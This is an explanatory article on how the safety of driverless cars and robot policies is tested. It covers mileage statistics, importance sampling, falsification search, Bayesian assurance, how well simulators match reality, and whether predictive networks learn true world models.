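Kalra and Paddock's calculation still applies to a first deployment, because a company can't put 100,000 driverless cars on public roads to find out whether it should be allowed to. Most of Waymo's 300 million miles came after it had started carrying passengers. Some people dismiss the calculation because these fleets are so large. One of Kalra and Paddock's tests, which measures the death rate to within 20%, takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with 100 cars. Derek Jones, who studies software engineering, called the 400 years "just silly" because it assumes so few cars. He pointed out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would finish in 14 years. His arithmetic is right, but Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a reply on an engineers' mailing list, answered that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass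 operation in the first place.

### What an average leaves out

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In another incident, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that similar incidents in May had already led to a pause and corrective action. According to Waymo, the recent incidents involved no collisions or injuries, so they would not have affected its crash rate.

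Even a fault that kills people may hardly change the average death rate. For example, a system might always misread a certain warning sign, meet it once every 200 million miles, and kill someone in one of every ten encounters. The fault would add 0.05 deaths per 100 million miles, less than 5% of the human rate, and would have about a 13% chance of killing anyone in a test of 275 million miles. If the company then expanded to a region where the sign is 100 times as common, the same fault would add 5 deaths per 100 million miles, more than four times the human rate from all causes. Showing the system a few dozen of these signs on a closed road would have exposed the fault within a day, but only if someone had thought to test that sign.

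The three cars at Burlingame also show a problem with treating miles as independent. Cars in a fleet usually run the same software, so they share its faults. A million miles on the same few streets will repeat many of the same situations, and so provide less evidence about the system than a million miles spread over many places.

Miles driven before a software update may not show how safe the updated system is. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constant changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles. Waymo's recent totals imply at least seven million miles a month. If every update restarted the count, a month without a death after an update would show only that the rate was below about 43 deaths per 100 million miles. Restarting the count is probably unnecessary when an update leaves most of the software alone. But a retrained network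 can change its response to any image, so the developer needs evidence that the old results still apply.

### Oversampling dangerous encounters

Most miles are uneventful and say little about dangerous situations. In a simulator, testers can make dangerous encounters more common than they are on the road and then correct for having done so. Statisticians call this importance sampling. If P(x) is the probability of scenario x on the road and q(x) its probability in the test, the estimated crash rate is

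(1/n) × Σ c(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) ÷ q(xᵢ)

The sum runs over the n scenarios in the test, and c(xᵢ) is 1 if scenario i ended in a crash and 0 if it didn't. The weight P ÷ q makes each oversampled crash count for less.

For example, suppose that in one encounter in 10,000 a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, and the car hits 20% of these pedestrians. If nothing else causes crashes, the true crash rate is 2 in 100,000. A test of 1,000 ordinary encounters would probably not include a single pedestrian behind a van. The tester therefore makes half of the 1,000 encounters this kind, and the car crashes in about 100 of them. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimate is

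100 × 0.0002 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00002

This is the correct rate, with a typical random error of about 10%. Ordinary sampling would need about 5.6 million encounters to be as precise.

The saving depends on the tester knowing which encounters are dangerous. Suppose the car also crashes in one in 100,000 ordinary encounters, perhaps because it sometimes misreads a shadow. The true crash rate is then 3 in 100,000. The test includes only 500 ordinary encounters, so there is a 99.5% chance that none ends in a crash, which would leave the estimate near 2 in 100,000. In the rare test that includes such a crash, the crash has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to about 100 times its usual value. The method is still correct on average, but almost every test will underestimate the crash rate.

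### Training the traffic

Dangerous situations in real traffic are harder to oversample than a pedestrian behind a van, because they often involve several drivers and take several seconds to develop. Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), trained a neural network to create such situations. Every tenth of a second, each simulated car either changes lanes or picks one of 31 levels of acceleration or braking. The cars normally drive as recordings suggest human drivers would. At selected moments, the network makes one of them do something dangerous, such as cutting in, with a probability it has learned.

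The network has to intervene rarely because the weight of a drive is the product of the ratios P ÷ q for every decision. Where a car behaves normally, the ratio is 1 and the weight doesn't change. If the network altered hundreds of decisions, most weights would be tiny and a few enormous, and the estimate would be useless.

Feng and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from rewards. Nearly all the training data came from moments when no crash was possible, which made it hard for the network to learn from the few useful ones. The researchers removed the moments with no prospect of a crash soon and joined the rest together, which is why they call the method dense. In one experiment, where the aim was to cause as many crashes as possible, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data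 made no progress.

The table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Setting | Ordinary simulated traffic | Trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car, highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
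| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

Feng and colleagues checked the method for the two-lane highway by running about 234 million drives in ordinary simulated traffic. The car crashed in about 1.6 of every 10 million drives. In the trained traffic, it crashed in about 3 of every 1,000, and the weighted estimate agreed with the one from ordinary traffic. The method also worked on a second driving system without retraining. This is strong evidence that the weighting works inside the simulator.

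The evidence about the real world is weaker. On the tracks, a real Lincoln drove among virtual cars, so the tests measured how it responded to traffic more than whether its sensors would have detected real vehicles. Feng and colleagues say that results from their ordinary simulated traffic can represent real-world safety because they built it from recordings of human driving. But their work mainly covers road geometry and moving objects, two of the six layers in a standard scheme they mention for describing driving scenarios. Weather and temporary road changes belong to other layers, so the test would not have included the closure at Burlingame.

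### Searching for any failure

Testers who only want to find faults can ignore probabilities. They can use falsification, which is a search for a single scenario in which the system breaks a stated requirement. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim as finding one with as little simulation as possible.

The most common method gives each run a score for how close it came to breaking the requirement. If a car has to stay ten feet from any pedestrian, the score could be the smallest distance during the run minus ten feet. A run that passes at 14 feet scores 4 and one that passes at 11 feet scores 1. The search program then tries scenarios similar to the second run, perhaps with the pedestrian starting half a second earlier, until it finds a negative score or runs out of time. (A related method, adaptive stress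 testing, looks for the most probable failure.)

Many search methods vary a few numbers, such as the speed of the car ahead. This doesn't work well for a car with a camera, because the tester can't choose an image independently of where the car is. Elimelech and colleagues instead vary the surroundings and use the simulator to compute what the car would see. Their program makes a small change to the surroundings and simulates only the part of the run that the change affects. In tests on a simulated car that avoids obstacles, their program did better than the alternatives they tried.

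When a search finds a failure, the result is useful even if nobody knows how likely the scenario is, because engineers can replay the failure and look for its cause. A search that finds no failure is harder to interpret. If a tester draws 10,000 scenarios at random with the frequencies of real traffic and finds no failure, the 3/p rule gives an upper limit of about 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate. The rule doesn't apply when a search program tries 10,000 scenarios and finds no failure, because the program chose them for their scores. It may have used 9,000 runs on one kind of crossing and never tried rain. An unsuccessful search is better evidence if the same method has found faults in similar systems, but it still gives no failure rate.

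### Starting from prior confidence

The probability that a system is safe after it passes a test at 95% confidence depends on how much reason engineers had to trust it beforehand, and it need not be 95%. Suppose that among 100 candidate systems, 10 never fail and 90 fail at exactly the rate the test is meant to rule out. Each bad system has a 5% chance of passing, so all 10 good systems pass along with four or five bad ones, and nearly a third of those that pass are bad. If 90 of the 100 were good, only about one in 180 of those that pass would be bad.

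Conservative Bayesian inference, developed by Strigini, Povyakalo and Bishop, uses this. According to Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI, if reviews of the design give engineers 90% confidence that a system has no faults, and it then works m times without failure, they can be reasonably confident that it will work another 10m times. Without the prior confidence, they could barely expect it to work another m times.

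The calculation needs to know how often the system would fail if it did have a fault, which nobody can say. The method gets around this by assuming the worst possible answer. Let m be a million miles. A fault that causes frequent failures would probably have shown up already, and one that causes extremely rare failures would probably not matter in the next ten million miles. The worst case is in between, at about one failure every four million miles. A system with that fault has a 78% chance of surviving the first million miles and a 6.4% chance of surviving all 11 million. The probability of surviving the next ten million, given that it survived the first, is therefore at least

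(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.064) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.78) ≈ 0.93

By comparison, someone who began by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely would put the probability at only about 9%.

Most of the 93% comes from the prior confidence. Before the system had driven, there was a 90% chance that it had no faults and would never fail. The million miles raised the guaranteed figure by about three percentage points. If the engineers had started with 50% confidence, the figure would be about 60%. The result is a good reason to examine a design carefully before testing it, but it can't correct a careless estimate of the prior.

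Rushby considers this the best explanation of how assurance works for aircraft. Each period of safe operation gives confidence in a further one about ten times as long, until the total covers the lifetime of the fleet. Cars are harder because nobody expects them to be free of failures, and engineers can't review a large neural network as they would ordinary software. Strigini says in his reply to Jones that he and his colleagues have since extended the method to driving and to changes in the car or its use, but that strong claims remain hard to prove. Confidence after a period of safe operation still depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

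To get that confidence, Rushby suggests testing the system's world model separately from its actions. The tester compares the model with a known simulated world, then obscures features such as lane markings until the two no longer match. Rushby calls the whole proposal highly speculative.

### Where the probabilities come from

Failure-free driving, importance sampling and conservative Bayesian inference all require the test to represent the conditions the system will meet, with the right probability for each. Suppose the pedestrian in the example is behind the van in five encounters out of 10,000 instead of one. The true crash rate is then five times the estimate, and running more simulations only makes the wrong figure more precise. Falsification doesn't need the probabilities, but its search can't find a scenario that the simulator can't produce.

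Strigini says the assumption of unchanging conditions is normally wrong. He still thinks the calculation is useful, because a claim that lacks enough evidence even under ideal conditions will certainly lack it under real ones. The 3/p rule can therefore show that a company has driven too little, but it can't show by itself that the company has driven enough.

Rare scenarios are the hardest to assign probabilities to. Rushby mentions a set of scenarios in which 26 cases covered half of all pedestrian accidents, while the other half took 5,287 cases. Each of those 5,287 accounts for about one accident in 10,600 on average. Measuring a frequency to within 20% takes 96 events by Kalra and Paddock's formula. Researchers would therefore need records of about a million pedestrian accidents to measure the frequency of one typical case from the second group that precisely.

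Testers can check part of a scenario model against driving records. If the model predicts 40 sudden cut-ins per 10,000 miles and the cars record 60, something is wrong with it. Agreement on cut-ins is some evidence that the model gets ordinary traffic right, but little evidence that it gets construction closures right. For closures, testers can use a method that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how often a new closure will have a layout missing from the records. If a developer sorts 1,000 recorded closures by layout and finds 80 layouts that occur only once, the chance that the next closure has a new layout is about 80 in 1,000, or 8%. Like conformal prediction, this method works only if new closures come from the same mixture as the recorded ones.

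## Can a simulator stand in for the world?

Even a test with every scenario probability right will give the wrong crash rate if the car behaves differently in simulated encounters than in real ones. Take the pedestrian who steps out from behind a van. For a simulated car to hit her as often as a real one would, the simulator has to get three things right:

- The sensor data have to lead perception to the same errors. If the real detector would miss her dark coat against a dark hedge, but the simulated hedge is bright green, the simulated car will stop for her.
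- Other road users have to react plausibly. If the car slows down, she may hurry across or step back, and the driver behind has to brake.
- The physics has to respond to the car's actions. A car on wet leaves needs more road to stop than one on dry asphalt.

A simulator's images don't have to look real to a person. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) states the requirement for perception as f(s) = f̂(g(s)) for every state s of the world, where f is the real detector and g(s) is a short list of facts about the state, such as the distance to a pedestrian. The model f̂ predicts from these facts whether the detector will detect the pedestrian, so the simulator needs no images at all. But someone has to choose the facts, and if they leave out coat colour, the model can't reproduce errors that depend on it.

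If a simulator produces images, testers can run the same network on a real recording and a simulated copy of it. *NeuroNCAP* (2024) did this with 14 driving scenes and two driving networks. One network detected objects practically as well in the copies as in the originals, while the other's detection score differed by about 3 points between the two. A simulator can therefore be faithful enough for one system but not for another.

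### Four kinds of simulator

| Kind | Where the scene comes from | What it cannot test |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | A recording of real traffic | How others respond when the car departs from the recording |
| Hand-built | Artists' models, traffic rules and a physics engine | Errors that depend on how real things look |
| Reconstruction | A 3D copy made from recordings | Views far from the recorded ones |
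| Learned | A generative model trained on video | Physics the model has not learned |

In the simplest log replay, the software under test controls nothing. It outputs what it would do at each moment, and the tester compares this with what the recorded driver did. The results are a poor guide to closed-loop driving, where the software's actions affect what happens next. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found a gap between the two kinds of result, and planning more often did not necessarily close it. In other versions, the software drives the tested car among recorded traffic. *DriveE2E* (2025), which replays traffic at 15 intersections this way, lists as a limitation that other road users don't react to the tested car. If the tested car brakes unexpectedly, the car behind may hit it, though a real driver would have slowed down.

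In a hand-built simulator such as CARLA, other cars can react and a physics engine calculates forces and collisions, but appearance is the weak point. *Cam2Sim* (2026) ran one driving system three times each on a real road, in a plain simulator, and in a simulator with images reconstructed from the real place. The system completed the scenario in all three runs with the reconstructed images but in none of the runs in the plain simulator. A tester with only the plain simulator would probably have blamed the driving software for a failure that the artificial images caused.

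A reconstruction looks right only from viewpoints close to where the camera has been. According to *Argus* (2026), the driving simulator AlpaSim therefore keeps the car within 4 metres of the recorded path. The car can swerve into the next lane but can't turn into a side street.

A learned simulator generates each new image from the previous ones and the system's latest action, so it can show views and events that nobody recorded. Developers can also combine different kinds of simulator, as *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) does by replacing AlpaSim's reconstruction with a learned video model. But a purely generated video has no record of what it shows, so somebody has to label objects such as pedestrians, just as in a real recording.

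### An example with four policies

To check a simulator, researchers run the same policies in it and in reality, from matching starting positions, and compare the success rates. Here is an invented example with two simulators:

| Policy | Reality | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 55% |
| B | 60% | 35% | 60% |
| C | 55% | 40% | 80% |
| D | 20% | 10% | 20% |

Simulator X is more useful for choosing a policy because it correctly ranks A first, even though it is 17.5 points too low on average. Simulator Y has the right average and is exactly right about B and D, but it ranks C first.

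The usual measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation r, which is 1 if the simulated rates rise in a straight line with the real ones. It is 0.98 for X and 0.67 for Y. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, added a second measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy i, find every policy j that the simulator puts in the wrong order with i, and take the largest real difference in success between them (zero if there are none). Then average over the N policies:

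MMRV = (1/N) × Σ max |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|

where R is the real success rate. Simulator X reverses only B and C, which really differ by 5 points, so its MMRV is (0 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0) ÷ 4, or 0.025. Simulator Y puts A below both B and C, and B below C, which gives (0.25 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0) ÷ 4, or 0.175.

X may be right about B and C. If each real success rate comes from 20 trials, chance typically moves it by about 11 points. A tester would need about 1,500 real trials of each policy to detect a 5-point difference reliably. MMRV therefore gives little weight to swaps between nearly equal policies.

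A single very bad policy in the sample can also inflate a simulator's correlation. Without policy D, which does badly everywhere, Y's correlation drops from 0.67 to −0.79. A simulator can therefore look good even if it is poor at choosing among fairly good policies, which is what the developer needs it for.

A system can have the same success rate in simulation and in the real world but fail in different situations. For example, a car could fail 40 out of 100 scenarios both in simulation and on the road, but not the same 40. Waabi, a self-driving company, argues that developers should compare how a car drives in identical real and simulated scenarios, because similar overall statistics can't show whether a simulator reveals a system's specific deficiencies.

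### Robot arms in simulated rooms

Most published comparisons involve robot arms, which can repeat a task many times without endangering anyone. The starting point was SIMPLER, a set of simulated environments built by Li and colleagues. To match the physics, they replayed recorded commands in the simulator and adjusted the simulated arm's stiffness and damping until it followed the recorded path. To match the appearance, they placed a photograph of the real room behind the simulated objects and gave the objects and the arm realistic colours and textures.

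They tested six policies on three kinds of task, such as picking up a can and opening a drawer. The average correlation with real-world results was 0.92, and the average MMRV was 0.056. Ranking policies by how closely they reproduce recorded demonstrations, a common shortcut, did worse, with a correlation of 0.31 and an MMRV of 0.375. One of the six policies had barely begun training, which probably raised the correlation, as policy D does in the example.

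A better sign is that SIMPLER predicted a new result, that changing the arm's appearance would affect a policy called Octo-Base more than another called RT-1-X. In simulation, Octo-Base never succeeded with the arm's original colours but succeeded 29% of the time with one of the adjusted versions, while RT-1-X was less sensitive to the change. Li and colleagues then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, and Octo-Base's performance fell more than RT-1-X's.

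SIMPLER's pasted background works only with fixed cameras, but many newer policies use a camera on the robot's wrist. In *POLARIS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues instead reconstruct the whole room from a two-to-five-minute video and add a physics engine. They compared five policies in six rooms, using 600 real runs and over 93,000 simulated ones, and found an average correlation of 0.83 between real and simulated results. On an existing hand-built benchmark, nearly all of these policies scored between 90% and 95%, though some performed well in reality and others poorly.

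To get this result, Jain and colleagues had to change the policies. The original versions behaved too differently in the reconstructed rooms and the real ones for the simulator to rank them, probably because of small differences in lighting and shadow. The team therefore gave each policy some brief extra training that included about 350 demonstrations from other simulated rooms. They ran the retrained versions in simulation and the originals on the robot. That is reasonable for comparing research prototypes, but a developer checking whether a particular system is safe would be running a slightly different system in the simulator.

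### Robot arms in generated video

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind replaced the physics engine with a video model. They started with Veo 2, which generates video from text, and trained it further on robot recordings. Given the current view and the robot's next movements, the model generates what the robot's four cameras would show. The policy responds to these images with new movements, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. People then judge whether the robot did its task.

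The team compared eight policies on five tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The whole study included more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked the policies accurately, though they succeeded less often in simulation than in reality.

They also used an image editor to add things to the scene that the policies had not seen in training, and then recreated the edited scenes in the real world. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object to pick up would hurt performance the most, a new background less, and a soft toy lying nearby the least. The correlation across the four kinds of change was 0.86, but this is weak evidence, because four pairs of unrelated numbers would give a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in seven. The videos also showed the policy ignoring a pink brush it had been told to pick up and going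 for a familiar banana.

Later studies report even closer agreement. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) started 4,186 simulated runs from the opening images of real ones on RoboArena, a public ranking of robot policies. Across eight policies, the simulated scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the real ranking's scores, and the runs took about 100 GPU-hours in total. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002 for six policies in 90 matched sessions each. But its simulator received each policy's full sequence of actions with the first image, so the policies apparently did not have to respond to generated images. This is an easier test than a closed loop, in which one badly generated image can lead the policy to a wrong action.

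Such errors add up because the simulator generates each image from its own earlier ones. If each short segment of video has a 98% chance of being right, an episode of 25 segments has only a 60% chance of being right throughout. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied seven video models and 324,000 generated segments, which they chained into episodes of about 20 to 30 segments each. People then scored whether each episode ended as the real one had. The video's ability to keep following the robot's commands over a long episode mattered most, more than how realistic the images looked.

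### Waymo's tornado and elephant

Waymo (2026) announced a learned driving simulator in February. It builds on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's model for generating interactive scenes, which was trained on a large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained the model further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can send the car along a different route from the recorded one, move other road users and change the traffic lights, or describe the weather, the time of day or a whole scene in words. The simulator can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo car's sensors would record.

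Waymo's simulated examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. A fleet will almost never record such things, and a simulation reconstructed from its recordings can't supply them. Waymo calls its own simulations "hyper-realistic", but its announcement doesn't include a figure for how closely a car's driving in them matches its driving on the road.

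Waymo could measure how well its simulator matches ordinary traffic by repeating recorded drives in it and comparing what the car does. It probably has no recorded drives near a tornado to compare. Simulated lidar data are especially hard to check, because a video can show what an elephant looks like but not how laser pulses reflect off one. These scenes can still help engineers find faults, but avoiding simulated elephants, even a thousand times, is weak evidence that the car would avoid a real one.

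Developers also have to choose which scenes to generate, even when a simulator can generate almost any. A simulator with these controls can presumably generate a closed freeway lane, yet nine months after the announcement three Waymo cars drove into a real closure. It isn't clear from outside whether the company had simulated closures like that one.

### When the simulator has the same gaps

A learned simulator may have been trained on the same recordings as the system under test, in which case it can miss that system's mistakes. Suppose a robot arm learned to move cups from demonstrations in which a person always succeeded. No cup slipped in those demonstrations, so the arm grips too loosely. A simulator trained on them also has no examples of slipping, and it may show the cup arriving safely in the bowl. The robot would then pass the test despite its loose grip.

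Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, looked for this effect. They took successful demonstrations, spoiled the robot's movements, for example by weakening its grip or making it let go early, and ran the spoiled versions to see which failed. They then had a published model that predicts the outcomes of actions score 484 of the failures. Even after further training on its official data, the model predicted success for 80% of them and distinguished failures from successes no better than chance. In tests with a real arm moving a cup, a video model trained only on successes generated video closer to success for 27 of 30 failing attempts.

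They attribute this to the training data, which contain only one action for each situation. A model can fit these data without learning that a different action would have led to a different result. Training on spoiled movements with their true outcomes reduced false predictions of success from 80% to between 30% and 43% in four repetitions, and from 27 in 30 to 10 in 30 on the real arm. But in the main comparison, the share of real successes that the model predicted as failures rose from 31% to 38%, and on a set of longer tasks the model still did no better than chance.

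Video models differ in how optimistic they are about a robot's success. *MiraBench* (2026) tested three of them on situations where the robot should have failed, with about 30 clips each. One showed a false success in 60% of clips, another in 38% and the third in none. DeepMind's simulator was, if anything, too pessimistic.

Hand-built simulators have a similar problem, because their designers may overlook the same things as the system's designers, such as jaywalkers.

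Generated video can also break the laws of physics. Choromanski and colleagues show an object appearing from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else. Jeon and colleagues found that simple pass-or-fail scoring penalizes the policy when an object it was carrying disappears. They use a language model to check the wrist camera's view for physical impossibilities and credit the policy for its progress up to the point where one appears. That makes the ranking fairer, but it adds another learned model that can be wrong.

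Disappearing objects are worse in a test of perception. If a pedestrian walks behind a van and the simulator fails to draw her coming out, software that has forgotten her will appear correct. A learned simulator with this fault can't test for the kind of error that contributed to the Cruise accident.

### Ranking policies and finding failures

Most of these researchers accept that a simulator's success rates may be wrong. They consider it good enough if it ranks policies correctly or finds failures that testers can reproduce in the real world.

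There is fairly good evidence that simulators can rank policies correctly on short robot-arm tasks, even when their estimated success rates are off. In *DREAM* (2026), a reconstruction underestimated success rates but ordered three policies correctly on both tasks. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), a learned simulator slightly overestimated success rates on three of four tasks, but its estimates still correlated strongly with real results.

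There are exceptions, though. Jain and colleagues tried a publicly available video model, Ctrl-World, in their six rooms. It misdrew objects as the robot handled them and clearly misranked the policies, with an MMRV of 0.23. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) found that some learned simulators put two well-known policies in the wrong order when they drew each image in only two steps, a setting that saves computing time. And *GroundedDream* (2026) found that uncorrected video models overrated weak policies most, which made good and bad policies look more alike. (Its standard of comparison was another simulator, not a real robot.)

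A correct ranking is in any case not enough for a first deployment, since the best of four policies may still be unsafe.

Finding failures is a more promising use of a simulator, because a real test can confirm each one. Choromanski and colleagues generated scenes with hazards in them and tested their best policy in those scenes. When told to grab a red block quickly, the robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it shut the lid on a pair of scissors lying on the keyboard. The team set up both scenes with real props, and the robot behaved the same way.

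These examples show that the method can work, but not how often. The team does not report what share of simulated failures turned out to be real, or how many real failures the simulator missed. The misses are more worrying, because nobody follows up a simulated success. A model like the one Xu and colleagues tested, which mistook 80% of failures for successes, would miss most of the failures the tester was looking for.

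Real trials can also correct a simulator's success rate. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) simulate many scenes and run the real robot in a random few of them. Suppose a policy succeeds in 70% of 1,000 simulated scenes. In 50 of these, the simulated robot succeeds 34 times and the real one 29 times. The simulated success rate is 10 points too high in those 50 scenes, so the corrected estimate is 60%. The method also gives a confidence interval that is valid however inaccurate the simulator is. In their experiments, the method needed 20% to 25% fewer real trials, but in one case the simulator was too inaccurate to save any.

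How many real tests simulation can replace depends on how well it predicts each trial, which is harder than predicting a policy's average result. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) derives a limit for a similar method, tested on driving data. However many simulations a tester runs, the variance of the estimate falls by at most a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results in the same scenario. The tester can therefore skip at most about a quarter of the real tests when ρ is 0.5, and about four-fifths when it is 0.9. A simulator can rank policies almost perfectly and still have a low ρ, because chance differences between trials average out over hundreds of them.

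This kind of correction helps little with rare failures. If a car fails in one encounter in a million, 300 paired encounters will almost certainly include no real failures. By the 3/p rule, seeing no failures in 300 encounters is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1%, ten thousand times the true rate, whatever the simulator predicts. Luo and colleagues say that measuring such rare events is critical to validation but needs separate work.

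## Does a system that predicts well have a correct model of the world?

A network's predictions can be nearly always right even when its model of the world is wrong. Researchers have often found this in small worlds where they know every rule. Testers mostly judge learned simulators and driving systems built as a single network by their predictions, because neither keeps a list of objects with labels and predicted paths. Uber's 2018 software kept such a list, so investigators could read its mistakes directly.

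### Directions for a taxi

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned taxi rides in Manhattan into lists of directions. Each list gave the starting junction, the destination and then a compass direction for every step of the route. They trained transformers, the type of network behind large language models, to predict the next direction without ever giving them a map.

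One network learned from 2.9 million shortest routes between junctions. The direction it predicted was almost always legal, meaning there was a street that way. For pairs of junctions it had not seen in training, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible.

The researchers then forced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's direction with a random legal one and let it continue from there. The table gives the share of routes that stayed valid for this network and for another trained on random routes.

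| Chance of a detour at each step | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 steps, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each step, roughly a third of routes would include one. About the same share failed, so almost any detour seems to have been enough to make a route fail.

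Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that the networks' routes implied. They kept the real junctions and added a false street only when a route required one. Even for the network trained on random routes, the map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above other streets. A few random errors would not explain this, because when the researchers put errors into correct routes at the same rate, the map they recovered was much closer to the real one.

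### Two tests on a map with three junctions

Suppose junctions A, B and C lie in a row from west to east, with a two-way street between neighbours. Every trip starts at A, and U-turns are legal. A network predicts east for the first move and a U-turn for every move after that. Its predictions are always legal because every street is two-way, but they depend only on the last direction and involve no map.

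Vafa and colleagues propose two tests that this network would fail. One of them, compression, checks whether a network allows the same continuations after two histories that end in the same state. "East" and "east, east, west" both end at B, where the car can go either way. The U-turn network fails because it allows only west after the shorter history and only east after the longer one.

The distinction test checks whether a network allows different continuations after histories that end in different states. The history "east" ends at B, where the car can continue east, and "east, east" ends at C, where it can't. Both histories end with the same word, so the U-turn network allows the same continuations after both and fails this test too.

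The tests compare whole sequences of moves because the legal moves from two different states may not differ until several moves later. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a Connect 4 board with columns 1,000 discs high, on which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

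The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 for compression, where the true map scores 1, and found 20% of the sequences that separate one state from another. The network trained on random routes found nearly all of those sequences but scored only 0.50 for compression. It was also much larger and was trained on about 30 times as many routes. But another network as large, trained on 31 million slightly altered shortest routes, did about as badly as the small one, so variety in the training routes probably mattered more than size.

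A tester could adapt both tests to a driving network without looking inside it. The distinction test could use two recordings that end with the same view of a parked lorry, but in one of them a police officer has just stepped behind it. The car should respond differently to the two recordings. In the compression test, the car could reach the same empty street by two different routes, and it should drive the same way after each. The scores would be harder to calculate, because Vafa and colleagues worked with a finite list of states and exact rules for moving between them, and nobody has such a list for a real street.

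### Ellipses and forces

In a follow-up, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how closely predictions fit the true values, and 1 is a perfect fit.)

A network could predict orbits in at least two ways. Kepler described them as ellipses, and someone who has fitted an ellipse to a planet's past positions can continue the curve. Newton explained them by a force between the star and the planet,

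F = G × m₁m₂ ÷ r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also answers questions that Kepler's ellipses do not, such as how strong the force is at a given moment.

The researchers tested whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law by training it further on 1% of the true forces in our solar system and having it predict the rest. If its predictions of orbits already depended on masses and distances, a few examples should have been enough, but the forces it predicted were inaccurate. They then repeated the test with 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the predicted forces. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One of them, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), does not include distance. The program found Newton's law every time when it used predictions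 from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned piecemeal rules of thumb. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found a more specific cause. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 numbered bins, and it started training with no information that neighbouring bins were close together in space. It learned this only partly, so it lacked a good measure of distance for calculating a force.

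Liu and colleagues gave their own networks coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. What the networks learned depended on how many past positions they received. With 100 positions, their internal numbers matched the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (an R² of about 0.998) and the force only roughly (0.9). With only the last two positions, they matched the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the dimensions of the ellipse only roughly.

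The networks with the ellipse made better long-range predictions because noise has less effect on a curve through many points. A developer who chose by prediction error would therefore have picked a network without Newton's force. That network would work well for a planet orbiting one star, but if a second star passed by, the ellipse couldn't be used to calculate what happens next. As with Rakow's pedestrians and their shirts, whether the model is good enough depends on what the system must use it for.

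### The board inside Othello-GPT

There is also good evidence that a network trained only to predict can develop a real internal model. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games of Othello, in which players capture discs by trapping them between their own. The network was given each game as a list of numbered squares, with no board or rules. Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memory alone can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers retrained the network without all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

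The researchers then looked for the board inside the network with a probe, a small classifier that tries to read a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. Their probe classified each square as black, white or empty. At the seventh of the network's eight layers, it misclassified about 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified about 26% when they applied it to an untrained network with random numbers.

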